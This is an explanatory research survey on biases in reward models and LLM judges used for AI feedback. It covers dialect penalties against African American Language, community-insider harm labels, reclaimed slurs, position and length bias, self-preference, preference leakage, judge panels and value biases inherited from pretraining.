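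*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 17 reward models, comparing African American Language with White Mainstream English, which other papers call Standard American English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 items from RewardBench, excluding programming questions, and used software to convert each prompt and both answers into African American Language. Some of the software's rules change grammar, for example by dropping "is", and others change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

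All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model preferred a refusal for "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but an answer that gave out a PIN for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers also compared the scores for the same answer in the two dialects. On the texts converted by software, every model favoured mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). On 2,365 pairs of texts written and translated by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two had no significant preference. These texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they are unlike the answers that reward models normally score.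 Some of the penalty on the converted texts may be for odd writing, because in an earlier check, speakers of the dialect gave the software's pronunciation rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 reward models scored a mainstream reply above one in the user's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar tendency in all six open language models it tested, which favoured mainstream continuations of text in the dialect. This preference may not harm users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The fall in accuracy is harder to defend, because nobody benefits when a reward model prefers the worse answer.

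### A gap that changes direction

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models and found no consistent penalty for African American Language. Each model scored the same correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, once with the problems in mainstream English and once with them in African American Language. Eight models had a statistically significant gap, with five favouring the mainstream version and three favouring the African American Language version.

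The direction of the gap also depended on the task. On average, the ten models favoured mainstream English by 0.43 points on algorithm problems, but favoured African American Language by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. The gap on mathematics was not significant, and all the effect sizes were small, at 0.25 or less. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 gave opposite results. The one built from the base version of Llama 8B favoured mainstream English by 0.41, and the one built from the instruction-tuned version favoured African American Language by 0.19. One pair is too few to show that instruction tuning usually reverses the gap.

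The two studies are compatible because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer, while Elle changed only the dialect of the question. A reward model could penalise African American Language in answers but not in questions. The gap Elle found may also have little effect on training, because the preference labels would stay the same if the question lowered every answer's score equally.

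Together, the studies show that dialect affects reward models' scores even when the meaning stays the same. They do not show a fixed bias against African American Language that a developer could correct by adding a constant to the score. Neither study trained a language model on the scores, so the effect on users is unknown.

Chat models tend to reply in standard English to speakers of other varieties, according to earlier work cited in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026). A typical pair for labelling would therefore be a question in African American Language with two answers in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues converted the answers as well as the question, and Elle scored one answer at a time, so neither tested this case. It remains unknown whether the question's dialect changes which answer wins.

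Elle also had eight language models solve the problems, and all of them did worse when the problems were in African American Language. GPT-5.5, using step-by-step reasoning, fell from 91.1% accuracy to 88.0%. This gives some reason to expect mistakes from AI judges, since a judge that misunderstands a question is more likely to pick the wrong answer. These errors may be more random, though, than errors caused by a dislike of the dialect.

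### Language models as judges of dialect

Feedback models are usually general language models, and these rate dialect more consistently than reward models do. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American Language as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and 18 rated the texts as more toxic.

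Preference labelling usually puts two texts in front of the judge at once, which may make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each with a mainstream version of the same message. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the mainstream versions more favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time. When they saw both versions together, the gap grew for most traits, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. This increase may not be general, because other versions of Llama did not consistently show it.

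Under Bai and colleagues' harmlessness principle, the judge should choose the answer closer to what a polite and friendly person would say. A judge that rates a dialect as less polite than the mainstream variety would tend to choose the mainstream answer, even if both answers said the same thing. This can happen only when the two answers differ in dialect, as they might if a user asked for song lyrics or dialogue.

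*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. But when Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in side-by-side comparisons, the gap widened for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Telling an AI judge the dialect can therefore make its ratings worse if it associates the dialect's name with a stereotype.

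The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but increased it for eight of the 12 when it compared tweets side by side.

### Missed harm and amplified harm

Labellers from outside a community can accept a text that its members consider toxic, or object to one that its members consider harmless. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) call the first mistake missed harm and the second amplified harm. They collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Six people rated each post, three from the group it was about and three from outside it.

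Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders overstated harm more often than they missed it, especially in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. They missed harm more often than they overstated it in posts about Asian people, and the two mistakes were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Some of this disagreement is chance, since two sets of three people from the same group would also disagree on many posts, but the differences in ratings between insiders and outsiders were statistically significant.

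These results concern human raters, but Suvarna and colleagues also compared automated systems with the insiders' verdicts on 669 test posts. They report each system's accuracy and its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses. If 40% of the test posts were toxic, as in the full dataset, these two figures imply the following errors.

| System | Accuracy | Missed harm, share of all posts | Amplified harm, share of all posts |
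| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API (classifier) | 58.6% | 35% | 7% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 63.6% | 31% | 5% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 67.9% | 4% | 28% |
| o4-mini (language model) | 69.7% | 3% | 28% |

The classifiers, built to detect toxic text, mostly missed harm, probably because the posts come from a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate with few obvious slurs. The language models rarely missed harm but made the outsiders' more common mistake of labelling harmless posts as harmful. If one answer engages with a remark that the group itself finds harmless and the other is more guarded, a feedback model with this tendency would favour the guarded one. In Aakanksha and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4 missed about half of the harm that native speakers saw.

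The researchers had GPT-4o invent an online discussion around many of the posts, which changed some of the human verdicts. This added context did not make the judgement easier, and GPT-4o's accuracy on these posts was only 64.2%.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels from insiders, outsiders or both, and tested it against the insiders' verdicts. Accuracy was 64.3% before training, 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with both sets pooled and 75.2% with insiders' labels. Most of the improvement came from training on human labels, whichever group supplied them. Insiders' labels were probably better than outsiders', but the model trained on them got only two more posts right, out of 669, than the model trained on the pooled labels.

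### When members of a community disagree

Reclaimed words are harder still, because members of the same community often disagree about them. *ModelCitizens* used the insiders' verdict as the standard for everyone else. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) examined whether insiders agree about three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the anti-gay slur) and the b-word. They recruited 21 people from communities that have reclaimed these words. Six to nine of them labelled each set of 100 posts, and said whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the community, and whether it should if the author did not.

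The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API. The last two columns of the table show how far the API's score was, on average, from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Word | Annotators' agreement on whether the use is reclaimed (alpha) | Perspective's distance if the author is an insider | Perspective's distance if the author is an outsider |
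| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gives a post the same score regardless of who wrote it. For posts with the n-word, that score was close to what annotators wanted when the author was an outsider, but far too high when the author was an insider. Perspective also made errors unrelated to reclaiming a word. In Britain, the f-slur can mean a cigarette, and Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 of them at once.

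The annotators' agreement with one another was low for the b-word and no better than chance for the n-word, so choosing annotators by identity does not guarantee consistent labels. The sample was small, was recruited through organisations for AI researchers and included people from several countries, so it cannot show how divided each community is.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight newer systems based on language models on the same 300 posts. Four were general models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. The systems had to decide whether each use of a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' chance-corrected agreement with the annotators' majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero.

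The paper concludes that the systems handle language reclaimed by Black communities worst. The annotators' disagreement makes this hard to establish, because a majority vote among people who agree no more than chance is close to random, and no system could match it reliably. Across the three words, the more the annotators agreed with one another, the more the systems agreed with them. WildGuard's result is easier to interpret because it flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them. However, its developers designed it for chatbot conversations, not standalone posts.

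Chance and Chang also tested whether it helps to define reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt, which is the closest evidence here on what a constitution could do. The definitions moved GPT-4o and two other systems closer to the majority vote, but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away. The models used the wording of the definitions in their explanations, whichever verdict they reached.

The researchers gave ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, an added sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the researchers attribute the gain to the overall drop in probabilities, not to the model getting better at telling the two uses apart. They warn that the model could also miss more real abuse. A feedback model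 that responded the same way would be more likely to choose the answer that shortens the birthday message, even when the sender is the bully.

A feedback model can take a speaker's identity into account only if the user volunteers it or the developer infers it. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting an author's identity, even to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. Identity may also not be enough to judge whether a reclaimed word is acceptable. One trans person they interviewed did not use the f-word because they felt that gay men who are not trans had reclaimed it. Even with the information that both friends are queer, a feedback model could wrongly predict that the recipient would welcome the greeting.

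## Preferences for surface features and for model-written text

A feedback model can have all the relevant facts about a user and still choose the worse answer because of its position in the prompt, its length or the model that wrote it. Four tendencies cause such errors, and each needs a different test.

| Tendency | The judge favours an answer because | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position bias | it comes first, or last, in the prompt | Swap the order |
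| Surface-feature bias | it is longer, more polished or more flattering | Change only that feature |
| Predictability bias | its wording is what the judge would expect | Compare equally good answers that differ in how probable the judge finds them |
| Self-preference | the judge, or a model from the same family, wrote it | Compare the judge's verdict with outside judges' verdicts on the same answer |

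A family here is a line of models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen. Preferences for surface features and for model-written text overlap. A language model writes by picking words to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers are usually predictable to it. A model that writes long answers and favours long answers will favour its own.

In Bai and colleagues' method, both answers come from the same model, so a fixed preference for the judge's own text applies equally to both and cancels out. Self-preference can affect the labels when a dataset pairs answers from different models. The other three tendencies can affect any pair.

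### Position

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

Some reversals are random. Suppose a judge picks the answer it favours with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. Its two verdicts will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, the probability of disagreement is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is at least 50%. The judge from Google's Gemma 2 family reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, so random variation alone cannot explain its verdicts. If it followed position alone, it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

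These models date from 2024, and some later ones are much less sensitive to the order of the answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, moved the better answer from first place to second and measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25.4% for Kimi K2, but 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders corrects for position bias, but a pair becomes a tie if its verdict reverses. A developer who used the Gemma judge would need two verdicts on every pair and get no preference from almost four pairs in five. Showing each pair once, in random order, takes half as many verdicts and turns position bias into random noise. The error becomes systematic only if position is correlated with something else, for instance if the newer model's answer always comes first.

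### Length and polish

Researchers test for a preference for a surface feature by adding the feature to an answer and trying to leave the rest unchanged. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the versions for 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

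The models favoured the altered version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate is the better measure of error, because people like some of these features too. Models chose lists in 89.5% of cases, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges were weak on flattery instead, choosing the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The two versions had much the same content, so the human votes were probably close on many pairs, which would inflate all these disagreement rates.

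The reward models may have learned these preferences from small imbalances in their training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward model's choice was 0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

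Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer and kept the original winner. After training on these, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. The method therefore needs a human baseline, or it may train away a preference that people share.

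Zhou, Huang and colleagues ran a harder test. They added a surface feature to the worse of two answers, removed it from the better one, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Among LLM judges, length overturned between 11.2% of correct verdicts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 73.8% (Auto-J-13B, a model trained as a judge). Among reward models, length overturned 12.5% to 38.2% of correct verdicts, and attractive formatting overturned 20.4% to 50.2%.

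These rates exaggerate the bias of the strongest judges. Across all 12 biases in the test, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right, and a bias toward the worse answer cannot explain those 291. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes were far more one-sided, with 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts this weakness poorly. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B each picked the better answer in about 83% of unedited pairs, but the edits reversed 11.4% of one model's correct choices and 23.3% of the other's.

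Longer answers can also be better answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that the link effectively disappeared after accounting for human ratings of the same answers. Either the extra length was useful or people and judges overrate length to the same degree. In both cases, the judges showed no sign of valuing length more than people do when scoring ordinary answers, so the large effects in edited pairs may appear mainly when answers are longer without being better. Reinforcement learning can produce such answers by rewarding padding.

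### Telling self-preference from better answers

Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's and picks its own 70% of the time. Its answers may be better. If outside judges pick those same answers 65% of the time, only the difference of five percentage points needs an explanation other than quality.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference as this difference. In the terms of the Bradley-Terry model, outside judges choose the answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the gap in quality, and the judge itself chooses it with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$, where $b$ is the bonus for its own text. Here

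$$\delta=\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx 0.62,\qquad \delta+b=\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}\approx 0.85,$$

so the bonus is about 0.23. The same bonus would raise a 95% win rate only to 96%. A judge that easily beats its rival can therefore look less biased than one in a close contest, even if both give their own answers the same bonus.

Chen and colleagues used a panel of three other models as outside judges. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the panel picked them 54.5% of the time, so there was no sign of self-preference. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Qwen picked its own answers 53.8% of the time, 4.8 points more than the panel's 49.0%. With 500 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences mean little. The panel agreed with human choices on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

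Measured self-preference was largest in tiny models, at 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B against 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Poor judgement could produce much of the effect in weak models. If a weak model's answers deserved to win 5% of the time but the model judged at random, it would pick them 50% of the time and appear to have a 45-point self-preference.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings as the outside standard and separate several causes with a regression. For judge $j$ scoring an answer that people rated $S$, the main terms are

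$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency (not the quality gap above), and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ratings. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus for those of other models in its family. Suppose $\delta_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25. If people give a rating of 0.5 to both the judge's answer and one from a model outside its family, the judge scores its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. The human rating plays the same role as the 65% in the earlier example, and $\gamma_j$ corresponds to the unexplained five points.

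They fitted this to nine judges' scores for 5,364 answers, each rated by three people on six criteria. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but they were as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

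The method depends on the human ratings. Average agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.28, partly because most answers received similarly high marks. If the raters missed a real difference in quality, it could appear in the regression as self-preference. The pattern still held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other model families.

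### Family preference without self-judging

Awuni and colleagues never showed a judge its own text, so they measured only its preference for its model family. Their results show that the obvious measure, whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than other families' answers, can be misleading. In the table, support is the average share of a comparison that an answer wins.

| Family | Its judge's support for its answers | Its judge's average support for other families' answers | Other judges' support for its answers |
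| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first column with the last holds the answers constant and changes only the judge. The lift is then 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing the first two columns instead makes the Qwen judge seem strongly biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair, because that comparison doesn't account for the Qwen answers being better and getting more support from every judge.

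All four lifts were statistically significant, and adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect. The average lift of 6.7 points probably underestimates the effect for more consistent judges, because every pair with reversed verdicts counted as a tie. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, though these pairs are a selected group in which the Qwen judge is overrepresented.

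### Predictable text as a possible cause

A judge model may favour answers from its own model family because they are easy for it to predict. Wataoka and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges score predictable text higher whoever wrote it. Żatuchin (2026) notes in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* that this would make self-preference a special case of a preference for familiar text.

Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each token in the answers. The typical probability was about 50% for answers from the judge's own model family and 25% for the rest. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but stayed significant.

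This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because clear, competent writing may be both easier to predict and better. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. A direct test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which removes some of each model's habitual phrasing. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. Wording seems to account for a good part of the effect. The rest may come from the answers' content or from traces of the original wording.

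### Why recent studies disagree

Three studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether judges favour their own text. They also made different comparisons.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points. A judge counted as choosing its own answer only if it did so whichever answer was shown first. The researchers measured bias as the rate of such choices minus a baseline, which was how often the judge consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5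 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

The baseline corrects for how steady a judge is, but not for whether its model's style is popular. If most judges favour the way LongCat writes, LongCat will often choose its own answers even if it doesn't favour them for being its own. Similarly, a judge whose model writes plainly could seem to mark itself down if plain writing is unpopular. Matching the scores is meant to prevent this, but GPT-5 and Gemini scored answers on five criteria, while the judges under test chose the better of two answers, so the two standards may differ. Checking how often the other judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did for families, would separate self-preference from a preference for a popular style.

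Żatuchin found no detectable tendency for models to favour their own text. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Each of the five had also written descriptions, so he could test whether a model chose its own text more often than the other four chose it. Across 21,828 choices, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

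But all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human-written ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin's result does not rule out an own-text bonus below about four points, so an effect like the 3.4-point family lift for Llama is still possible. The models are also old, and two descriptions written from the same facts differ little in substance.

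Medical advice leaves much more room for disagreement. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

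The next table shows four of the judges. The average places are calculated from the paper's win rates and mean ranks. The last column compares each judge's score for its own answers, out of 5, with the score from outside judges.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from outside judges | Rank advantage | Score advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
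| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on whether scores or rankings are compared. By score, GPT-5.6 Terra is the harshest critic of its own answers, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A judge that is strict with every answer will produce this pattern, because the score comparison does not correct for how strict or lenient a judge is overall. Only the ranking would affect a preference label. Rankings also have a limit, because an answer cannot place higher than first. Outside judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its advantage of 0.97 places is almost the largest possible.

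The small effects for the two Qwen models are less certain because their answers ranked last, and a judge that ranked partly at random would move weak answers toward the middle. Random ranking cannot explain the GPT models' results, since outside judges already placed those models' answers around the middle or higher.

Hiding the authors' names hardly changed the average advantage, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce it either. The judges must be responding to something in the answers, such as their style, evidence or medical conclusions.

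A plausible cause of self-preference is that a model favours the conclusions it would reach itself. If its training leads it to recommend one treatment, it will tend to write that recommendation and to rank it highly. Whether this is an error depends on whether the treatment is right, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians' judgements. Earlier work cited by Żatuchin found that, on questions with checkable answers, most of the self-preference of strong judges was justified because their answers were correct.

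Models' preference for their own text was undetectable for product descriptions and large for medical advice. This may be because the two tasks leave different amounts of room for opinion, though the two studies also used different generations of models. Neither figure is a general estimate of self-preference, so a developer would need to measure it on the kind of prompts used in training.

### Relatedness through training data

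A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's text. Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues call this problem preference leakage. Their paper *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges inflate scores when they share a model, a lineage or a developer with the source of the text, according to Apartsin and Aperstein's *CoEval* (2026).

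The finding suggests that training on a model's answers passes on traits that the same model scores highly as a judge. If GPT-4o writes the training answers and supplies the preference labels, the labels will tend to favour whatever the trained model has copied from it. Testing the trained model with GPT-4o as the judge would hide the problem, because GPT-4o would score the same traits highly again.

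Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same chat data and measured self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. The developers' own versions, trained on separate data, showed 6.1 and 7.6 points. With shared training data, the judges favored their own answers less, but probably because their answers and tastes had become more alike. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased.

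### What panels of judges can correct

Swapping the order of two answers has no effect on a judge's preference for length, polish or a model family's style, since the judge sees the same texts either way. More structured questions may help. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. They report that self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. However, the new procedure also had judges compare answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, so the reduction may not come from splitting up the question.

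The most common advice is to use a panel of judges from different developers. Suppose a Qwen judge and a Yi judge each add 7.6 points to their own family's answers. When a Qwen answer is compared with a Yi answer, the two bonuses cancel. If a four-judge panel has one Qwen judge and none from the other answer's family, averaging the scores reduces the Qwen bonus to about 1.9 points. Apartsin and Aperstein go further and bar judges from scoring answers from their own family.

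The choice of judges can change a panel's result. In Awuni and colleagues' data, panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates disagreed with a balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Some of those disagreements must be close calls that any swap of judges could change, so the figure doesn't measure favouritism alone.

Averaging judges' verdicts cancels out their biases only when those biases point in different directions. In Apartsin and Aperstein's panel, some judges overrated long answers and others underrated them. But all five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment shared a preference for model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so any weighted average of their verdicts also lies in that range, far above the 36% for people.

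Some ways of combining verdicts could worsen a bias that most of the judges share. *CoEval* includes an option that gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. This is a sensible way to remove a broken judge when the majority is right. However, if all the judges except one overrate model-written prose, the option reduces the influence of the one whose verdicts match people's.

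A panel is also least useful in standard RLAIF, where both answers come from the same model and family bonuses cancel. A taste for model-like writing can still affect the labels, because one answer can be more model-like than the other, and training on those labels would push the model further in that direction. Disagreement between judges can expose gaps in a constitution, but judges who share this taste would agree, so a developer could detect the problem only by comparing the labels with people's choices.

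## Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The developer typically replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, then trains the model on preference labels. The rest of the network is kept, including its learned associations with words like "good" and "best". Training on the labels adjusts those associations, but the labels cover only a small sample of possible answers. Two reward models trained on identical labels can therefore disagree because they began as different base models.

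### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored 256,000. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers because it tests them all.

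One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom".

One pair could be a coincidence, so the researchers also measured how similarly each pair of the ten models ranked the tokens. Models with the same base model ranked them more similarly, but this association nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard (the coefficient was 0.05 for sharing a base model and 0.69 for leaderboard place). The two factors are hard to separate because the three highest-placed models were all built on Gemma and the next six were all built on Llama.

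Some of the values the researchers found probably come from the labels rather than from pretraining. On a website where more than 12,000 people had compared pairs of Wikipedia topics, "Black people" ranked about 203rd out of more than 7,000, but the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of harmlessness data, and that the reward models therefore learn to score these names lower in any context.

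### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether "love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns a person's own goals (freedom, success, ability), from communion, which concerns relationships with others (love, family, friendship). A published dictionary lists words of each kind.

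The researchers used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 54 versions of the question by varying its wording, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored nouns from the dictionary because scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken too much computing.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave high scores to agency words would instead have ranked them higher for both questions. The differences had effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, a little below the conventional threshold for a medium effect.

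The Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Both families had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how highly a model ranks those words as answers to any question.

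### Tracing the gap to the base models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already be present in the models they are built from. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 would answer the 54 questions with each of 82 nouns. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed these differences.

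They then looked for the largest differences between the two models without choosing the words in advance. Their method comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with that penalty the ideal result has an exact form. If $\pi_1(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the trained model's probability is

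$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The formula also works backwards. Given the two models, it yields the reward that would have turned one into the other:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

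The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect how the answers rank. The calculation gives an implicit reward, which describes how the preferences of Llama and Gemma differ even if Llama was not trained from Gemma.

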